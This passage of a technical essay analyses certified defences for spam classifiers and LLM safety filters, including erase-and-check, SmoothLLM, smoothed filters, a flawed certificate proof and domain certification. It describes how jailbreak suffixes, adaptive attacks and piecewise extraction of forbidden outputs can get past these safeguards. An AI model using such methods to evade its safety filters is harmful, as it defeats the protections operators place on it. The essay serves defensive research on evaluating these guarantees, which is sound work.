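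3. It sets a confidence threshold just high enough that very few of the reviews without a full certificate exceed it. The limit on "very few" allows for the attacker's ability to influence the confidence.
4. When a new review arrives, the software makes one noisy copy and approves the label if the confidence is above the threshold.

In the standard setup, approval takes one call instead of 1,950. The label still comes from a vote of 50 copies, so the total falls from 2,000 calls to 51. The variant with the fewest calls takes both the label and the approval from a single noisy copy. The shop can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy doesn't approve the label. In a test on images, this fallback certified slightly more inputs than the full certificate alone and used 829 calls on average.

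The saving comes at the price of a weaker guarantee:

Pr[the attack changes the label and the proxy approves it] ≤ α

By default, α is 5%. This probability is an average over future inputs, while a full certificate applies to the particular review the shop is checking. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can be higher than α for some classes of input. They suggest uses that can tolerate a few errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

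The proxy also approves fewer texts. On AG-News, with CERT-ED as the full certificate, the two approved these shares:

| Inserted words | Full certificate | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The 5% limit applies to all texts, not just those the proxy approves. With one inserted word, the limit would allow about 7% of the approvals to be wrong. With five inserted words, the proxy approves only 4.5% of texts, so the limit would hold even if every approval were wrong.

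For some texts, the shop could get a full certificate for the same price by taking fewer votes. If all of 50 votes agree, the shop can be 95% confident that p is above 94%. At a masking rate of 90%, this certifies five substitutions, one fewer than the maximum. When the votes are divided, a small sample gives a much smaller radius.

The 5% holds only if the reviews, before anyone edits them, resemble the ones the shop collected in the first step. Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can edit a text but can't control which texts arrive. A spammer who writes reviews from scratch breaks this assumption, and can keep submitting the kind of review on which the proxy makes the most mistakes.

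## What do the certified defences against jailbreaks prove?

A spam classifier needs a stable label in both directions, since a spammer wants spam labelled "genuine" and a malicious competitor might want genuine mail labelled "spam". A safety filter mainly needs to avoid passing harmful messages as harmless, because hardly anyone wants a harmless question rejected. The 2023 defence erase-and-check can therefore reject a message if the filter flags the message or any shortened version of it, without taking a vote.

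### Deleting what the attacker added

Let P be a harmful request, s the text that the attacker appends, and d the largest number of tokens that the procedure deletes. If s has at most d tokens, one of the versions that the procedure checks is P itself. From this, Kumar and colleagues derive, for every such s,

Pr[procedure rejects P + s] ≥ Pr[filter flags P]

The statement uses probabilities because a filter built on Llama 2 may answer differently each time. Averaged over a collection of harmful requests, it becomes the theorem:

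share of attacked requests rejected ≥ share of plain requests that the filter flags

No attack appears on the right-hand side, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate the certified accuracy of 92% without any adversarial prompts. They ran the Llama 2 filter 60,000 times on the 520 plain requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The figure is the same whether an attacker adds one token or a thousand. The smaller DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 requests in its test set, so its certified accuracy is 100%, although a filter that misses 2% of requests could get the same result.

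A majority vote over the same versions would give a much weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues show that it could certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens. The suffix's length in tokens would also have to be less than the number of versions of the plain request that the filter flags. That number can be small, because a request often no longer looks harmful once it has lost its last few words.

Rejecting a message after a single alarm blocks more honest customers, because a harmless message has to pass the filter in every version. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, a procedure with 21 versions would reject 19% of harmless messages. The measured results are better, partly because Kumar and colleagues prepared both filters for shortened text. They instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request is too short and incomplete, and they trained DistilBERT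 on shortened harmless prompts.

The number of versions also depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a message that arrives with n = 50 tokens, the counts are:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Growth | Up to 3 added tokens | Up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n × d | 148 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | n^d | 20,876 | about 114 trillion |

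In the last row, the procedure has to delete every possible set of up to three tokens. There is one way to delete none, 50 ways to delete one, 1,225 to delete two and 19,600 to delete three, for a total of 20,876 versions. If the attacker may insert k separate blocks, the number of versions grows like (nd)^k.

With the DistilBERT filter on one A100 GPU, the scattered mode took 0.32 seconds per prompt when checking deletions of up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. The harmless prompts in this test came from a set averaging only 14 tokens per prompt. A 50-token message has about 18 million versions with up to six tokens deleted.

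A faster variant checks a random 30% of the shortened versions. Kumar and colleagues offer it without a certificate, but their reasoning still implies a weak one. The original request has a 30% chance of being among the checked versions. If the filter recognises that request as harmful and the attacker can't predict which versions are checked, the variant therefore catches the attack with a probability of at least 30%. It caught more than 90% of attacks that used suffixes optimised automatically to get past the filter, probably because the filter also recognises many requests that still have a few stray tokens attached or have lost a word or two.

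### A request that the filter doesn't recognise

The theorem gives no protection when the filter fails to flag the plain request. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues raised this objection in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), soon after the defence appeared. They let the attacker write the whole message, including the request. In less than a day's work, they found a message that made the target model start a harmful answer, although the filter flagged neither the request nor the added text. They concluded that this breaks the claim of certified robustness.

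The theorem still holds, because the message Schwinn and colleagues used contained no request that the filter flags. They object to its assumption that the request is fixed, which they consider unrealistic because someone using a chatbot over the internet can choose the most effective combination of request and added text. Their evidence is thin. They give one example, which they admit is not a complete evaluation, and they print only the opening of the model's answer, which offers to help, so it is hard to tell how much the attacker gained. But the later tests with fluent jailbreaks support their objection, since erase-and-check made almost no difference in those tests.

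The theorem is still useful to the furniture shop because a short suffix can't hide a request that the shop's filter recognises. The shop can therefore concentrate on making the filter better at recognising plain requests, which is easier to study than all possible suffixes.

But the attacker can also change the request itself. If the attacker replaces one word of P, the procedure can delete the new word but can't restore the old one, and the filter may not flag what remains. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

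### A certificate that depends on fragile attacks

Alexander Robey, Eric Wong and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with SmoothLLM, which adds noise to the message and takes a vote on the chatbot's answers. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. The software makes N copies of the message and replaces a random share of the characters in each one.
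2. The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
3. The software returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

The certificate assumes that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails with every suffix that differs from it in at least k characters. The software can calculate how often random noise changes at least k characters of the suffix. If this happens in most copies of the prompt, most of the answers will probably be harmless.

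A threat model normally limits what an attacker can do, for example by allowing at most 100 added characters. The shop can enforce such a limit by rejecting longer messages. The k-unstable assumption is about how the chatbot reacts to damaged versions of the string the attacker sends. The shop can't check this when a message arrives, and nothing stops an attacker from sending a string that still works after k changes.

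The assumption is also stricter than it looks. If two suffixes of the same length both work for the same request and differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable, because each is a counterexample for the other. The certificate therefore covers a suffix only if every other working suffix of that length differs from it in fewer than k characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace this assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε when random noise has changed at least k of its characters. Let r be the probability that the chatbot's answer to a single noisy copy is harmless. Then

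r ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[noise changes at least k characters of the suffix]

The defence works if at least half of the N copies produce harmless answers, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that.

To find realistic values, they produced attack strings for 500 harmful prompts, changed some of the characters and measured how often the jailbreaks still worked. Success faded gradually as the number of changes grew. For Llama 2 and GCG, an automated attack that appends an often meaningless string, they fitted this curve:

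success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of such attacks and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6. The message has 240 characters, including the attacker's 100-character suffix, and the software changes 24 characters in each copy. On average, ten of the changes hit the suffix, and the chance of at least six hits is 97.8%. This gives r ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. With the N = 10 copies they suggest, their formula gives the defence a 99.998% chance of success, well above the 95% target. Three copies would already give 98.6%.

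The weak point is that ε comes from a curve averaged over many suffixes, while the definition concerns one particular suffix. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work after any amount of noise and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average success rate after six changes is 5%, so the formula gives an attack success rate of about 0.002% with the defence in place. The true rate is 5%, because the vote can't stop a suffix that works on every noisy copy of the prompt.

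The average also includes strings that fail even without noise. These make up roughly 70% of the total, since the curve gives a success rate of about 30% with no changes. An attacker would throw them away. Of the strings that do work, about one in seven would still work after six changes.

Changing characters weakens some attacks less than others. PAIR, which produces fluent, persuasive requests, depends more on the meaning of the text than on its exact characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that its success rate generally falls more slowly and levels off at a higher value, so they recommend a larger k for such attacks. But if the success rate levels off above ε, no k is large enough.

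Something similar happens with GCG when the noise replaces one consecutive block of characters instead of scattered ones. The curve for this case levels off at 4.3% and falls below 5% only after 28 changes. The software in the worked case changes only 24 characters per copy, so there is no certificate for ε = 0.05, even against the fragile attack.

Taking more votes doesn't help against a string that is sturdy enough. If ε is 60%, the defence's guaranteed probability of success is about 34% with ten copies and 2% with 100, because a larger sample is more likely to produce the wrong majority.

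Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who neither sees the random choices nor adapts the string to the noisy copies. Chen and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who has full access to the model and searches for strings that get through the whole defended system. On 50 AdvBench requests, SmoothLLM's answers contained a refusal phrase only 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues regard even these figures as optimistic, because randomness hinders the search. Checking for refusal phrases is a crude way to judge answers, but the results suggest that values of ε measured on ready-made attacks are weak evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who adapts.

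### Forty-six votes in a million

Chen and colleagues certify a safety filter without assuming anything about how fragile the attack is. The attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the request. Their smoothed filter works as follows:

1. The software replaces each token with probability β, either with a mask or with a random other token.
2. A second model tries to restore the original text.
3. A language model labels the restored text "safe" or "unsafe".
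4. After many repetitions, the message counts as harmful if the share of "unsafe" votes is at least a threshold τ.

With masking, the usual bound is that a share p of "unsafe" votes falls to no less than p − (1 − β^d) after d substitutions. A threshold of one half would therefore require heavy masking. That works for long news articles, but the requests in AdvBench average only about 16 tokens, and hiding 90% of them leaves one or two. Chen and colleagues instead set the masked fraction β to 10% and lowered the threshold to τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so 46 "unsafe" votes in a million are enough to reject a message.

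With GPT-4o as the labelling model and random replacement tokens, the average certified radius on 50 harmful requests was 2.02. An attacker could replace any two tokens of a typical request and the filter would provably still reject it. The average radius was 1.54 for Llama 3 8B and 1.02 for Vicuna 7B, two smaller models. Each certificate used a million noisy copies, and the experiments took about two weeks in total on eight H800 GPUs.

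The threshold largely determines these radii. Chen and colleagues recalculated the averages for three of the labelling models:

| Share of "unsafe" votes needed | Average radius with masks | Average radius with random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.01% | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for masks follow from the bound, which can't exceed 10% after one substitution when β is 0.1. A single "safe" vote brings the bound below 10%.

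For a radius of two, the filter must label more than 99% of the noisy copies of a harmful request "unsafe". It may give that label to fewer than 46 in a million noisy copies of a harmless message.

This could cause ordinary users' harmless messages to be rejected. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop, "How do I get rid of my old sofa?" At a masking rate of β = 10%, the software hides only the words "old" and "sofa" in about 4,800 of a million copies. The restoring model then has to complete "How do I get rid of my". If it fills the gap with something sinister once in a hundred times, and the labelling model labels those copies unsafe, the message gets about 48 "unsafe" votes and the shop rejects it.

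The danger seems real, because a restoring model that tends to fill masked text with harmful content also produces larger radii. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to restore masked text for the Llama 3 filter, the average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request even after the words that made it harmful have been changed. This helps when the original request was harmful, but it could easily make the filter flag harmless requests from honest users.

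Chen and colleagues chose the threshold with the help of harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of test questions for chatbots. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If none of a prompt's copies is labelled "unsafe", we can be 99% confident that the true share of its noisy copies that would get that label is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues make clear that this doesn't establish a false alarm rate for harmless messages in general. They did not test the threshold on a separate set of prompts from those they used to choose it.

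Using the filter would also take a lot of computation. The certificate concerns the exact share of "unsafe" votes, which the shop can only estimate. In the worst case the certificate allows, an attack lowers that share to 46 in a million. A shop that checks 100 copies of the message then has a 0.5% chance of seeing even one "unsafe" vote. To have a 99% chance, it must check 100,000 copies of every incoming message, including the harmless ones.

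Chen and colleagues report larger radii for attacks at the end of a message. They add padding to the end of the request and apply noise to everything after its first ten tokens. With β = 25%, the Llama 3 filter then has an average radius of 6.41. This radius is measured in replaced tokens within the noisy region and does not cover an added suffix of 6.41 tokens.

At β = 100%, their table gives an infinite radius, because the software replaces everything after the tenth token. The filter in effect reads only the first ten tokens, so nothing the attacker writes after them can affect its decision. Chen and colleagues warn that such a radius can be misleading, because a few words at the end can change what a message asks for. In their example, adding "Do not answer this" to a dangerous question produces a message that a person might reasonably consider harmless.

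### A radius that the proof doesn't support

Much larger radii at an ordinary majority threshold would be a great advance. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens for a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method always shows the model the system prompt and the formatting of the conversation, but only a random selection of k of the N tokens that the user wrote. It repeats this many times and refuses or complies according to the majority of the results. The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on prompts with hidden tokens, so that it would recognise a harmful request from fragments.

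The researchers' preferred setting keeps 70% of the tokens. In their tests, it reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the rates of two other attacks from about 70% to 1.5% or less. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. These results were measured and don't depend on the certificate. The researchers report no attacks tuned to the voting procedure, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

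The certificate is another matter. Let p_A be the share of votes for the winning decision and p_B the share for the other one. If the attacker replaces R tokens, let P(Z = 0) be the probability that a copy hides all of them. The theorem as printed certifies the radius R when

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2 × P(Z = 0)

The proof in the same paper arrives at a different condition. As with masking, only copies that show a replaced token can change their votes, so in the worst case p_A falls by 1 − P(Z = 0) and p_B rises by the same amount. The decision is therefore safe if

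p_A − p_B > 2 − 2 × P(Z = 0)

The paper states that this yields the inequality in the theorem, but the two right-hand sides differ by 1. The second condition, which is standard for this kind of smoothing, guarantees that the winning decision still has more than half of the votes after the attack, while the first guarantees only that it still has some votes.

A simple case shows that the printed condition is wrong. Suppose a user writes 20 tokens and each copy keeps 14 of them. The attacker replaces one token, which a copy hides with probability 6/20 = 0.3. Before the attack, the model refuses in every copy, so p_A − p_B = 1. The printed condition requires this difference to exceed 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it certifies that one replacement can't change the decision.

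Suppose the model complies whenever it sees a certain trigger word. Cheng and colleagues use such a "Trojan" classifier to argue that their bound can't be improved. If an attacker replaces one token with the trigger word, it is visible in 70% of the copies. The share of refusals then drops from 100% to 30% and the chatbot complies, so the certificate was false. The correct condition certifies nothing, because it requires a difference of more than 1.4, which no vote can reach.

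Under the correct condition, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of R only if copies hide all R replaced tokens more than half of the time. This sets a maximum for every setting:

| Tokens kept | Median radius reported | Largest radius the correct condition allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
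| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

Some of the reported radii are too large even for the printed condition. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 votes per prompt and a confidence level of 99.9%. If all the votes agree, the lower limit for p_A is about 0.99993, so the printed condition holds only if P(Z = 0) is above 0.00007. With 70% of the tokens kept, P(Z = 0) is at most 0.3^R, which is 0.0002 for seven replaced tokens and 0.000066 for eight. The largest possible radius is therefore seven, but the paper reports an average of 14.6 in one table and a median of 8 in another.

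The paper also counts insertions and deletions among the attacker's options, but the proof compares the two texts position by position and covers only replaced tokens.

With the correct condition, the method has the same trade-off as the other certificates based on hidden words. If it keeps 10% of the tokens, the method could certify up to six replacements, but the model would answer general knowledge questions only slightly better than chance.

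## What does an edit-distance certificate leave out that a security game would state?

Certificates for safety filters give a radius for each request, while cryptographers bound an attacker's chance of winning a game. Writing a certificate as a game makes the two easier to compare.

### The certificate as a game

For a filter and a limit of d edits, the game goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a harmful request x at random from a fixed collection and shows it to the attacker.
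2. The attacker, who has unlimited computing power and a copy of the filter, returns a text x′ within d edits of x.
3. The challenger runs the filter on x′ with fresh random choices. The attacker wins if the filter labels x′ safe.

If x has a certified radius of at least d, no choice of x′ helps. The attacker can win only if the challenger happens to draw a weaker request:

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ share of requests that the filter misses or certifies for fewer than d edits

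For a smoothed filter, this treats the vote shares as exact. Sampling adds a small error.

An average radius, such as the 2.02 for GPT-4o, doesn't determine this share. An attacker with two edits would never win if every request had a radius of two. If half the requests had a radius of four and the rest zero, the average would still be two, but the certificates wouldn't rule out the attacker winning half the time with a single edit. Chen and colleagues also plot the radii of individual requests, which is the information needed for the game.

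For erase-and-check, d is the number of appended tokens, and the bound is 8%, the share of requests that the Llama 2 filter misses. The bound holds even if the attacker sees x before choosing the suffix, because Kumar and colleagues' argument works for each request separately. Their printed theorem fixes the suffix before averaging over requests, so taken literally, it covers only an attacker who uses the same suffix every time.

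### Comparing the rules

The certificate game needs no hardness assumption, because no algorithm or computer can produce a winning text where none exists. In most other respects, the certificate game restricts the attacker far more than a game for jailbreaks should:

| | Encryption game | Certificate game | A game for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the starting text? | Attacker | Challenger, at random | Attacker |
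| What may the attacker submit? | Any two messages of equal length | A text within d edits | Any text |
| Computing power | Limited | Unlimited | At least that of real attackers |
| Attempts | Many queries, one guess | One | Many, each after seeing earlier answers |
| When does the attacker win? | The guess is right | The filter passes the text | The chatbot gives a harmful answer |
| Can the challenger check? | Yes | Yes | Only with an imperfect judge |
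| Hardness assumption | Usually | None | No suitable one known |
| Usefulness | Decryption must work | No requirement | Honest customers must get help |

If a request has a certificate, the filter rejects every text within d edits of it, so extra attempts within that range don't help the attacker. But an attacker who can get a new request after each failure can keep trying until a weak one comes up. If the chance of winning is at most 8% per draw, the chance of winning at least once in ten independent draws is at most 57%.

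The game also doesn't require the classifier to be useful. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that gives every input the same label with a score of 0.75. It gets a certificate at every input, although it has learned nothing.

### From the filter's label to the chatbot's answer

Even if an attacker gets a message past the filter, the chatbot may still refuse to answer it. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify the chatbot's answer rather than the filter's decision. The chatbot answers many noisy copies of the message, a judge labels each answer, and the certificate gives a lower bound on the share of safe answers. They warn that this may be difficult in practice.

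Even if every answer is safe before the attack, the masking bound guarantees only that a fraction β of answers will be safe after one token is replaced, where β is the fraction of tokens masked. A 99% guarantee would therefore require masking 99% of the tokens, which leaves the chatbot almost nothing to answer.

A filter can avoid this problem by rejecting any message that gets 46 "unsafe" votes out of a million. A chatbot can't do this because a customer sees only one answer, which means nearly every possible answer has to be safe.

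### An unknown starting point

The challenger in the game knows that x is harmful, but the furniture shop sees only the text that arrives. Suppose a spammer replaces eight words in a review, and the shop's classifier labels the result "genuine" with a certified radius of five. The label is wrong, even though the certificate correctly guarantees that up to five further edits won't change it.

Cullen and colleagues therefore object to describing a certified radius as the distance to the nearest attack. The label can't change within that radius, but the text at the centre may already be an attack. They argue that a shop can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. This goes too far if the shop has good reason to believe that attackers make no more edits than the radius covers. Without such a reason, the shop can't tell from the radius whether an attack has already changed the label.

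They also warn that radii can help attackers rule out nearby texts, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. Publishing a radius doesn't weaken the guarantee inside it, but it can reduce the work of searching outside it.

### One word can change the request

Replacing "steal" with "buy" turns "How do I steal a sofa from the shop?" into an ordinary question. A filter with a certified radius of one around the first question therefore provably rejects customers who ask the second. If a filter lets the second question through, the attacker who submitted it wins the certificate game, although the filter made no mistake. The certificate game lacks the encryption game's rule against trivial wins.

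Edit distance can also be large between prompts with similar meanings. "Tell me ways of getting furniture without paying" asks for much the same thing as the first question but shares no words with it, so it is nine edits away, as far as a nine-word text about the weather. Jailbreaks whose harm lies in the meaning of the whole text, like those that Pratap and colleagues tested, can be far outside any certified radius.

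Chen and colleagues turn the problem of the decisive word into a general limit, the Human Bound. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information somebody must remove before a request stops being harmful. Some text K edits away is then harmless, and a correct judge has to label it so. The radius R within which a correct judge's verdict stays the same therefore satisfies

R ≤ K − 1

For the question about stealing a sofa, K is one and R is zero.

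Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for 50 AdvBench requests. K − 1 averaged 2.12, slightly above the 2.02 they certified for GPT-4o. They conclude that the certificates come relatively close to the limit on these short requests.

The estimate is probably too high. Nobody outside the team repeated the annotation, and the example that Chen and colleagues use to explain K seems to count too many tokens. They set K to two for a request that is harmful only if it contains both a harmful action and a target. Removing either one would make the request harmless, so K should be one.

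### When a filter exceeds the Human Bound

The Human Bound limits a correct judge. It applies to a filter only under a consistency condition, which requires that whenever the filter flags a text near the original request, a correct judge also considers that text harmful.

With GPT-4o restoring the masked text, the Llama 3 filter had an average radius of 2.76, well above 2.12. If the annotations are right, at least one request has a radius above K − 1, and any such radius proves that the filter raises a false alarm on some text that has lost its harmful meaning. That text might be nonsense that no customer would send, but it might also be an ordinary question, such as one about buying a sofa.

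### Longer requests

To see how the certificates change with length, Chen and colleagues wrote each request up to five times in a row and certified the Llama 3 filter again:

| Copies of the request | Human Bound | Smoothing limit, 25% replaced | Average radius, 25% replaced | Average radius, 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 | 3.94 |
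| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 | 3.88 |

With 25% of the tokens replaced at random, the gap between the Human Bound and the certified radius grows from about one edit to eight. Most of this growth comes from smoothing itself. As with the spam classifier, the noise sometimes hits all K decisive tokens, so the share of "unsafe" votes can't exceed 1 − β^K. Chen and colleagues put this maximum into the certificate's formula to get the smoothing limit, which they call the Bayesian Bound. The certified radius stays within 1.34 edits of this bound throughout.

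With masks, the radius has a ceiling, however long the request is. Even if every vote is "unsafe" before the attack, the guaranteed share of "unsafe" votes after d replacements is only β^d. At a masking rate of 10%, this is 0.01% after four replacements and 0.001% after five. The filter's threshold is 0.0046%, so the radius can't exceed four, and the averages in the last column level off just below that. At a masking rate of 25%, the ceiling is seven.

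The Human Bound of 14.60 is less reliable. Chen and colleagues multiplied K by the number of copies, which assumes that an attacker must remove the harmful meaning from every copy. But in their example, the four words "Do not answer this" can make a dangerous question harmless. If overwriting the end of the fifth copy with those words has the same effect, a correct judge's verdict is stable for at most three edits. The widening gap may then be due as much to a loose bound as to weak certificates. Chen and colleagues also caution that repeated requests don't show how the method would perform on naturally long messages.

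They suggest measuring distance by meaning and adjusting the noise to each word's importance. Both changes would address the right problem, but they don't show how to prove tight certificates for such noise.

### The case for simple, measurable goals

A computer can count the edits between two texts and read the filter's label, so nobody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models needs more goals this easy to measure. In earlier work, mostly on images, limits on numerical distance or edit distance let different teams test defences under the same rules. Tests of language models often combine several harms, such as toxicity and copyright violations, into one score and rely on a judging model that its provider may change.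 When two teams report different success rates, it can be hard to tell whether the defences differ or only the tests.

Schwinn and colleagues propose working on narrow problems alongside the broad one. A team could test whether attackers can get a model to use slurs, which software can detect fairly reliably. It could also train a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a winning input exists and can recognise a win with certainty, as in the encryption game.

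The history of image research supports them only in part. Schwinn and colleagues themselves write that careless evaluation held the field back for a decade, and that later attacks broke more than 50 published defences. Clear rules did not prevent these failures but helped other researchers expose them. Gilmer and colleagues likewise see the many papers about small changes to images as evidence that measurable rules encourage further research. But they add that the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

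Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call a "reality gap". Some image classifiers that withstood small numerical changes failed when somebody changed the colours. People also found that they could jailbreak most leading language models of the time just by rewording a harmful request, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes a more modest case for certificates against small numerical changes. It calls resistance to such changes a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical, and argues that certification can end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. The requirement makes sense for images, because a tiny change to every pixel shouldn't alter what a picture shows. It also makes sense for misspellings and other text edits that preserve the meaning. But changing one word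 can turn a request about buying a sofa into a request about stealing one, and a filter that resists every one-word change must treat both requests the same way.

### Who is limited to a few edits?

Some spammers misspell words that filters associate with spam to get their messages through. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier researchers who designed a classifier to withstand this attack, because spammers commonly used it at the time. The number of changed characters is a reasonable measure of the attack, since readers still have to recognise the words. But a certificate that covers two changed characters would help little against a spammer who misspells 20 words.

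Malware is more disputed. Huang and colleagues consider edit distance a reasonable proxy for the effort required by attacks that repeatedly make small changes to a program without breaking it. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would make only small changes, because they can alter a program in countless ways without changing what it does. Some viruses already encrypt their main code and vary the routine that decrypts it.

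How much a certified radius of 128 bytes protects depends on the attacker. Someone who writes malware can rebuild the whole program, so the radius is a minor obstacle. But an unskilled attacker who has only a copy of a known virus may be unable to change much without breaking it, so the same radius could be a real barrier. Gilmer and colleagues mention such unsophisticated attackers as a plausible target for malware classifiers.

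## Can unwanted outputs be bounded for every possible prompt?

Edit-distance certificates cover only texts close to a known request, but an attacker can word a jailbreak in any way. A guarantee can instead allow any prompt and limit what the model writes. The furniture shop might want a proof that its chatbot almost never writes love poems, whatever customers type.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, define two guarantees of this kind. An atomic certificate concerns one particular text y. It states that for every prompt x,

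Pr[the model answers y | x] ≤ ε_y

A domain certificate states that, for any prompt, a language model produces each text in a set F of forbidden texts with probability at most ε.

F need not contain every off-topic text. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want a text and whether it could hurt anybody. No attacker would want "The sky is blue" repeated three times, and it couldn't hurt anybody, so a medical chatbot's operator can leave it out of F. Love poems are harmless too, but users may request so many that the computing bill becomes a problem, which gives the operator a reason to include them in F.

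### A guide that never sees the prompt

VALID, the algorithm that Emde and colleagues propose, uses two models. The general model L is capable but open to attack. The guide G is a small model that has learned only from permitted text. The algorithm has four steps:

1. L reads the prompt x and proposes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software computes L(y | x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide writes y without any prompt.
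3. It accepts y if log₂[L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is an allowance in bits per token that the developer chooses.
4. If it rejects y, L proposes another answer, up to T times in total. After T rejections the chatbot declines to answer.

To prove a bound, fix an answer y and a prompt x. Step 3 involves no randomness, so the software either always rejects y for this prompt or always accepts it. If it rejects y, the chatbot never gives that answer. If it accepts y, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). L has at most T chances to propose y, so in both cases

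Pr[the chatbot answers y | x] ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, so no prompt can change the bound.

Suppose k = 3 bits and T = 1, and L proposes either an answer about sofas or a love poem. Both have 20 tokens, and L gives every token a probability of 0.1. With per-token probabilities for the guide that Emde and colleagues use as an illustration, the calculation is:

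| | Answer about sofas | Love poem |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| log₂ of the ratio L/G | 20 × log₂ 2 = 20 bits | 20 × log₂ 10 = 66.4 bits |
| Allowance kN | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
| Bound for any prompt | 2⁶⁰ × 0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸ | 2⁶⁰ × 0.01²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²² |

Another prompt might still get the poem accepted, but it would have to make the poem less likely under L. Asking L to repeat the poem word for word makes it more likely and so raises the ratio. The best possible prompt for the attacker leads L to give each token a probability of 0.08, eight times the guide's. The software then accepts the poem, but L proposes it with a probability of 0.08²⁰, which is exactly the bound.

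### This love poem or any love poem

The limit applies to each wording separately, as in the jailbreak oracle problem, but a customer who wants a love poem will usually be happy with any wording of one.

Suppose some prompt leads L to choose among 13 equally likely words at each of the 20 positions, and every combination is a love poem. The guide still gives each word a probability of 0.01. L's probability per word is 1/13, or about 0.077, which is less than eight times the guide's, so the software accepts every poem. There are 13²⁰ possible poems, or about 2 × 10²², and each has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, which is below the certified limit of 10⁻²². The chatbot still writes a love poem every time. Real poems don't allow such a free choice of words, but the example shows that the certificate alone can't rule out a prompt that always produces an unwanted output.

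Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the bounds for all forbidden texts, because there are far too many and nobody can describe F precisely. On paper, the sum for forbidden texts of N tokens is

Pr[any forbidden text of N tokens | x] ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F_N)

where G(F_N) is the total probability that the guide writes such a text. In the example, 2^(kN) is about 10¹⁸. A limit of one in a billion would therefore require a guide that writes forbidden 20-token texts with a total probability below about 10⁻²⁷, and no feasible amount of sampling could establish that. For 200 tokens, the factor is about 10¹⁸⁰.

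In practice, Emde and colleagues take the largest bound over a finite sample of forbidden texts. For an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from this sample per year, they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. This is small enough if the sample contains a single text, which would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. With 1,000 texts, the certificate allows up to 315 appearances a year, and ε would have to be about a thousand times smaller to bring the total back to 0.3. Nearly all love poems are outside the sample, so ε doesn't limit how many the model produces in a year.

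The limits are also weak for short answers. If an attacker requests the forbidden poem one token at a time, the limit for each piece is 2³ × 0.01 = 8%. The certificates would then allow the attacker to collect all 20 tokens in about 250 requests. A minimum length of ten tokens would reduce the limit for a ten-token piece of the poem to about 10⁻¹¹, but the attacker could ask for a shorter piece padded with permitted words.

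### The cost in refusals and test scores

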